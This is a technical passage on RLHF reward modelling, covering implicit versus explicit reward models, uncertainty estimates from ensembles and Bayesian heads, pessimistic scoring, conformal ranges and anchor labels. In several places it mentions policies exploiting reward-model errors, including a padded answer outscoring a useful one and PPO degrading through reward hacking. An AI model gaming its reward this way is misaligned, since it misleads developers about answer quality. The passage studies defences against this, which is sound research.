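Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training answer. A penalty steers the corrections towards parts of the reward that don't affect which policy reinforcement learning would choose. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

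### Implicit and explicit reward models on the same data

The policies in these examples are also reward models, because anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate the implicit reward of a new answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared such implicit reward models with explicit ones, the ordinary kind with a scoring layer. Each pair of models started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differed only in how they calculated the score:

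explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here h(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the prompt and the whole answer, and u is the list of weights in the scoring layer.

Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which they marked as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, with three random seeds each, and tested them on paraphrases of these answers.

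| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models did far worse than guessing. They ranked nearly every paraphrased disagreement above the paraphrased agreement, the reverse of the preference in the training data. Both kinds of reward model used the same base model and the same raters' choices, so changing the formula for the score was enough to reverse the ranking of unseen answers.

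### Why "Sure" does not follow "Yes"

Razin and colleagues explain the result by calculating how one training step changes the score of an unseen answer. They first assume that training leaves the internal representations fixed. Suppose the step uses a comparison in which "Yes" beat "No". The explicit score of a new answer y to the same prompt x then changes by

step size × h(x, y) · (h(x, "Yes") − h(x, "No"))

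The step size here includes a factor that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. If the base model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, the score of "Sure" rises by the same mechanism as in the linear reward model.

The implicit model calculates the probability of a one-word answer from the representation of the prompt alone, which is the same for every answer. Each word has its own output weights, and each training step changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Nope" both start with an implicit reward of zero, because the policy starts as the reference policy. Since their weights never change, their rewards stay equal however long training lasts.

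Razin and colleagues prove this for any set of one-token training answers, if both models can fit the data and the learning rate is small enough. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, with ties counted as half correct, however good the base model's representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly. This direction separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin in the representation space.

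The theorem predicts 50%, while the paraphrase test gave about 2%. Longer answers behave differently because the change in their implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. For a preferred training answer, a pair of identical tokens adds to the sum when their contexts have similar representations. A pair of different tokens can subtract from it, especially if each would have been plausible in the other's place. A paraphrase consists largely of such substitutes, so rewarding one wording of an agreement can lower the implicit reward of another. For a rejected answer the signs reverse, and the implicit rewards of its paraphrases can rise.

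The calculation holds the representations fixed, so it leaves out the effect of training the rest of the network. The reversal still occurred in experiments where Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on standard datasets with six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds. They trained some reward models on UltraFeedback and the others on RewardMATH, a set of maths problems with correct and incorrect solutions. For the UltraFeedback models, the changed-wording test used test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new-subject test used maths and code. For the RewardMATH models, the changed-wording test used maths answers from another benchmark, and the new-subject test used general chat and code.

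| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results support the theory most clearly. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on familiar data, but the implicit models fell nearly to chance on maths answers from a different source. The UltraFeedback results are less clear because the explicit models were more accurate when the wording changed, but also lost more accuracy relative to the original test (8.7 percentage points against 4.4). Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' lower accuracy on the original test to the same weakness, since even ordinary test answers express familiar content in new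 words.

The explicit models also separated answers by wider margins, relative to the spread of their scores, in all six tests. Earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers found that wider margins make reinforcement learning easier. But wide margins help only if the ranking is right, and on new subjects after maths training, the explicit models had wider margins but accuracy close to chance.

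Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them. This counts against another possible explanation, that such a model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. The model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β and correct answers start with a total probability of one in a trillion, that probability can stay below three in a trillion.

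One test of the argument used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is generally hard. Implicit reward models built on Pythia-1B distinguished correct from incorrect cycles 99.3% of the time on test data, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones, yet the implicit models generated no correct cycles. In further tests, the gap between the two kinds of model remained when the explicit models also used the representations of intermediate tokens, and when the implicit models left out the reference policy.

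After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models did better than the explicit models on maths and code by 9.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the explicit models' advantage on familiar data. Reliance on particular tokens does not explain this result. Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably affect how the two kinds of model generalise, and leave open whether implicit models are consistently better under some kinds of change.

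## Uncertainty estimates: whether a reward model can tell where it is guessing

Explicit and implicit reward models both return one number per answer, so a score supported by thousands of comparisons looks the same as one that comes entirely from the base model and the training procedure. An error bar beside each score would help a developer decide which scores to trust and which answers to show raters next.

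The error bar should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, not noise in the raters' choices. If raters have compared two answers 10,000 times and split evenly, a predicted probability of 50% is almost certainly right. A Bradley-Terry model can give the same 50% for two answers unlike any that raters have compared, where it is only a guess.

### Ensembles of models, adapters and heads

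The most common method is to train several reward models and use the standard deviation of their scores as the error bar. These can be whole models, ideally from separate pretraining runs as in the T5 experiments, but that takes a lot of compute. A lighter ensemble shares one frozen base model and gives each member its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the network's layers. The lightest also shares the features and trains only a separate scoring layer, or head, for each member. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, used eight adapters or 20 heads.

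In the earlier linear example, the better answer was always one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and verse never varied. Suppose 20 linear heads are trained on that data from random starting weights. Gradient descent moves each head's weights on accuracy and length until they sum to 1.386, but leaves its weight on verse unchanged. The heads therefore disagree about verse only because their starting weights on it differed. The error bar is 1 if the developer drew those weights with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 if every head started at zero.

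### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head gives a similar error bar without training several heads. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. Each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, so λ is the strength of the prior. The comparisons then narrow this distribution. A standard approximation, due to Laplace, makes the result normal as well, with covariance H⁻¹, where

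H = Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, δ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, p is the fitted probability that one answer beats the other, and I is the identity matrix. An answer with feature vector z has uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The difference between two answers' scores has uncertainty √(δᵀH⁻¹δ), where δ is the difference between those answers' feature vectors.

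Now let v be a feature direction of length 1 that never varies within a training pair, so that δᵀv = 0 for every pair. Every term in the sum disappears when H multiplies v, which leaves

Hv = λv, so H⁻¹v = v/λ and √(vᵀH⁻¹v) = 1/√λ

The number of comparisons does not appear in this result. The table applies the formula to the linear example, in which the better answer wins 80% of the time. The table gives the uncertainty of a new answer's score relative to a reference answer.

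| New answer | 1,000 comparisons, λ = 0.01 | 100,000 comparisons, λ = 0.01 | 1,000 comparisons, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate, one unit longer | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| One unit less accurate, two units longer | 21.2 | 21.2 | 2.1 |
| Verse instead of prose | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The method gives a small error bar to the trade-off that raters judged and large ones to the two they did not, so it does find the gaps. More comparisons of the same kind shrink only the small error bar. But the size of the large ones depends on the prior. For the same rater choices, the range within one standard deviation for the chance that verse beats prose is 0.005% to 99.995% with λ at 0.01, 27% to 73% with λ at 1, and 47.5% to 52.5% with λ at 100.

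Held-out comparisons from the same source cannot show which of these ranges is right, because they never vary in verse either. A developer could estimate λ from the sizes of the weights that the data do determine. This is reasonable if raters care about verse roughly as much as they care about other features, but their comparisons don't show whether they do. The resulting error bar also depends on the base model's scaling, and doubles if the base model represents verse twice as strongly. *RewardUQ* tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to error bars of 32, 10 and 3.2 on a direction in which the data never vary. Each value worked best for at least one base model.

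### Two answers with the same features

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem differ in a single digit, which makes one of them wrong, and the base model gives both the same feature vector z. Both solutions then score w · z, so the difference in score is zero for every head in an ensemble and every set of weights w in the Bayesian distribution. The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between the two, with no uncertainty about the difference in score, although raters might choose the correct solution 99% of the time.

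Nearly identical features cause nearly the same problem. If the two solutions differ by 0.001 in an unvaried direction and λ is 0.01, the uncertainty of the difference is 0.01, so the prediction is 50% plus or minus 0.25 percentage points.

*RewardUQ* computes an interval for each answer separately and then compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. The resulting range of possible differences between the two solutions would be equally wide for two copies of the correct solution, so it carries no information about the wrong digit. Adapters and whole models can do better, because training changes their features and may separate the two solutions.

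### Centring, and errors that cancel out of the disagreement

Suppose one ensemble member scores answers A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at −5 and −6. Both put A one point ahead, and comparisons can determine only that difference. Yet the standard deviation of A's scores is 5.7, entirely because the free function C(x) differs between the two members.

Ensemble members therefore need centring before their scores are compared. *RewardUQ* adds the same penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues, proportional to (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², and notes that developers often overlook this step. The penalty acts only on training pairs, so the members' offsets could still differ on new prompts. Subtracting each member's score for one reference answer to the same prompt removes the offset exactly. A Bayesian head needs the same care, because a feature that all answers to a prompt share never varies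 within a pair, so it adds prior uncertainty to each answer's score but cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared.

Centring does not help with an error that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal such an error without outside information or further assumptions. They add h to an answer's true quality and subtract h from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. If five members all score a verse answer at 4, its true value could be 4, or it could be 1 with every member 3 points too high.

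Disagreement among ensemble members can fall, suggesting greater certainty, even as their average score becomes less accurate. Suppose five members have errors with variance 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the expected variance across members is 0.8, and the variance of the average score's error is 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance across members falls to 0.08, and the variance of the average score's error rises to 0.92.

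### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. They fine-tuned every member from the same small language model. Each member started with different random values in its final layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

The first experiment used active learning, in which a model's current uncertainty guides the choice of what to label next. The ensemble's training data came from raters' comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, the ensemble selected the comparison on which its members disagreed most from 16 random ones, up to a total of 4,096. This did no better than choosing comparisons at random, either on other Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

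That failure could have had other causes, such as comparisons that were all about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right answers. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on choices sampled from them. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for only about 13% of the variance. Disagreement was a poor guide to error even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that summaries given a 70% chance of winning a comparison won about 70% of the time.

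Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same base model. Fine-tuning needs little data because each member stays close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They did not test this explanation by pretraining several models. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from separate pretraining runs disagree more than those that share one, which fits the explanation. However, more disagreement is useful only if it occurs where the models make errors.

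### Four methods on RewardBench

The models in that study had at most 1.3 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) tested four methods on base models of up to 32 billion parameters. The first three were ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, and the Bayesian linear head. The fourth applied dropout to DPO's implicit reward, scoring each answer 20 times with different random parts of the network's final representation switched off. Each method started from either Qwen3, a general language model, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen3 already trained on 26 million comparisons. The training sets held 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the test was RewardBench.

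The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F count the correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF count the confident ones in each group. Suppose a reward model gets 80 pairs right and 20 wrong, and is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always reported complete confidence would score 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, so a high score is only weak evidence of that separation. To limit this problem, the researchers first discarded settings whose probabilities or error bars were badly calibrated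 on validation data.

No method was consistently best. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the features frozen did much better when they started from Skywork, but did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from plain Qwen3. The gains from increasing model size shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

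Starting from Skywork's frozen features means the error bar covers only the final weights, a drawback these scores don't measure. If training on 26 million earlier comparisons made the features treat confident and correct answers alike, for example, the Bayesian head can't represent that mistake.

*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test answers produced by optimising a policy, in order to separate the quality of the error bars from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. RewardBench pairs differ from the training data, so the results show how the methods cope with some change of source. But those answers were not selected for high scores under the reward model being tested, as they would be in a search. The case of most interest is an overrated answer with a small error bar, and RewardBench accuracy gives no estimate of how common such answers are.

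### Pessimism

If a reward model's error bars are accurate, a developer can use them to discourage a policy from exploiting scores that the data barely constrain. One way to do this is pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score in proportion to its uncertainty. Earlier rules include taking an ensemble's lowest score, or its average score minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive both rules from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

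They start from p, a probability distribution over the answer's possible true scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β times the divergence between them. The pessimistic score is the worst average the adversary can reach, with the payment included:

min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The result approaches the ordinary average as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest possible score as β goes to zero. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

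Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score an answer at 3 and two score it at −1, so the average is 2.2.

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

At β = 0.1, the normal approximation gives a score far below the lowest score from any ensemble member, and nothing in the ensemble justifies a score that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default, because ensembles are usually too small to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

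Pessimism can prevent the failure in the earlier example of a search over good and bad answers. Errors in that example had a standard deviation of 0.2 for good answers and 1 for bad ones, and the top score among 16 bad answers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.35 among 16 good ones. With β at 0.5, the penalty equals σ², which lowers the averages to −0.23 for bad answers and 0.31 for good ones.

This works only because the penalty used the true standard deviations. If the members shared most of their errors on the bad answers and the ensemble's standard deviation were 0.2 for those too, both scores would fall by 0.04 and the bad answer would still win. A Bayesian head has a different weakness. Its penalty on a direction that doesn't vary in the data is 1/(2βλ), so the prior alone determines whether the policy can ever write verse. With β at 0.1, the penalty for switching to verse is 500 points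 if λ is 0.01 and 0.05 points if λ is 100.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a choice to guard against the worst case, not a mathematical requirement. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian formulation of the same objective gives μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the scores of uncertain answers. The penalty is sensible when optimisation pushes a policy towards the reward model's errors, but it also lowers the scores of unusual answers that raters would have liked.

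### Whether the newer methods leave the support

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they say that the pessimistic score is only as good as the distribution p behind it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a reward model that predicts a range for each answer's rating. They use conformal prediction, which here means widening or narrowing the ranges on a held-out calibration set until the ranges contain the true rating at the chosen rate, 90% in their tests.

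They designed the ranges for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. One spuriously high score can dominate such a group. In their illustration, a padded answer scores 20 and a concise, useful one scores 8. The group's average is 9, so training discourages the useful answer. To prevent this, they multiply each answer's influence by

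signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that answer)

and calculate the noise variance from the width of the range. With a signal variance of 1, an answer with a noise variance of 0.1 keeps 91% of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 9 keeps 10%.

The main experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings on the support, in the test sets of the three datasets it trained on. For the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges, it explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variance in ratings, slightly more than the best of more than ten other methods. The 90% guarantee requires new answers to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If that set has no verse, the guarantee does not apply to a policy that has started writing in verse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training could make the ranges unreliable,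 and they leave broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work.

### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

A developer can also use error bars to choose which comparisons to collect. This use requires less than pessimism does, because the error bars only need to be larger where data are missing. In the linear example with λ at 0.01, the Bayesian head gives verse an uncertainty of 10. One comparison between a verse answer and an otherwise identical prose answer cuts that to about 5, and a hundred cut it to 0.2 if raters are evenly divided. Another 99,000 comparisons of the original kind would leave the uncertainty at 10.

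*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at scale. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, 30 open-weight models wrote answers, and an ensemble of heads estimated each answer's score and uncertainty. A selection rule picked two answers, a language model judged them, and the ensemble trained on the result before the next batch. The researchers then trained a fresh reward model and a DPO policy on the dataset each selection rule produced. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points out of 100.

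| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| A possible best against a possible worst (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random if, like Melikidze and colleagues, we treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. This agrees with what Gleave and Irving found four years earlier with much smaller models. The two rules designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality did better on both measures. These rules also use the uncertainty estimates, but the experiment doesn't show how much the estimates contributed, because it didn't include a rule that picked pairs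 only by the largest predicted gap.

RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can rank ordinary answers, which favours pairs with an obvious winner. But the work on best-of-n data showed that pairing the best answers with the worst can leave the scores of answers in between poorly constrained. So a developer who wants to close gaps in the support might still prefer the most uncertain pairs, though these benchmarks would not show the benefit.

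Any selection rule can choose only from the available answers. Thirty models produce a wider range of answers than one, but a trick that none of them uses stays outside the support of the preference data. Such a rule would also have no basis for picking the two maths solutions with identical features.

### Absolute judgements as anchors

Raters can also judge a single answer against a fixed standard, such as whether it is acceptable, which is called an anchor. In the example with six answers, D and E had no link to A, B and C. If raters judged one answer from each group against the same standard, their verdicts would determine the missing offset between the groups, given a suitable noise model and a standard that means the same thing for both. Raters would still have to judge F itself.

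Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use anchors to solve a related problem. They want a reward model that predicts both how good an answer is and how much people disagree about it. They assume that an answer's value varies from rater to rater with mean r and standard deviation s, in a normal distribution. The probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers is then

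Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, this is 76%. Doubling all four numbers leaves it at 76%, and so does adding a constant to both means. Comparisons alone therefore cannot identify the mean and the variance, however many there are.

Two anchors can. Let τ₁ be the standard for an acceptable answer and τ₂ the higher standard for a good one. The share of raters who place an answer above each standard is Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and Φ((r − τ₂)/s), which gives two equations for two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals those shares, the solution is

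s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

If τ₁ is 0, τ₂ is 2, and 84% of raters call an answer acceptable while 31% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so s and r are both 1.33. One anchor would not be enough even with unlimited comparisons, because multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from τ₁ by the same factor would change neither the comparisons nor the verdicts.

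The theorem covers only the support of the distribution that supplied the rated answers. For an answer outside that support, there are no shares to put into the equations, and the network extrapolates r and s as it would any other score. The variance s² also measures disagreement among raters, not epistemic uncertainty. More data would improve the estimate of that disagreement but not reduce the disagreement itself, so an answer that no one has seen can have a small predicted s.

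Fang and colleagues did test answers selected or produced by optimisation, using the reward models for best-of-n selection and to train a policy with PPO. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. Models with anchors did best in both tests. During PPO, the version without anchors soon deteriorated through reward hacking. In best-of-n, ranking answers pessimistically, by a low quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean, improved the selected answers further.

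These gains may come from the source of the anchor labels rather than from identifying the variance. The labels came from a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek language models, not from humans, so the anchored reward models learned from a strong outside judge that the others never had. Giving the same labels to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would separate the two explanations. The improvement was also uneven. After training on the MultiPref dataset with labels from one of the DeepSeek judges, the anchored model reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary model, but on a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2% and the ordinary model 59.3%.

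An outside judge can also expose errors that all members of an ensemble share, which disagreement among the members cannot reveal. But Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in a single judge's scores looks exactly like an error common to every member. If the members were perfect and the judge's errors had a variance of 0.5, each member would appear to have errors with a variance of 0.5, perfectly correlated with the other members' errors. Using two judges with independent errors removes this artefact, because only the members' own errors then appear in both sets of measurements. Two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors, so Afrin and Shihab suggest judges of different types, such as an exact automatic checker and a separate reward model.
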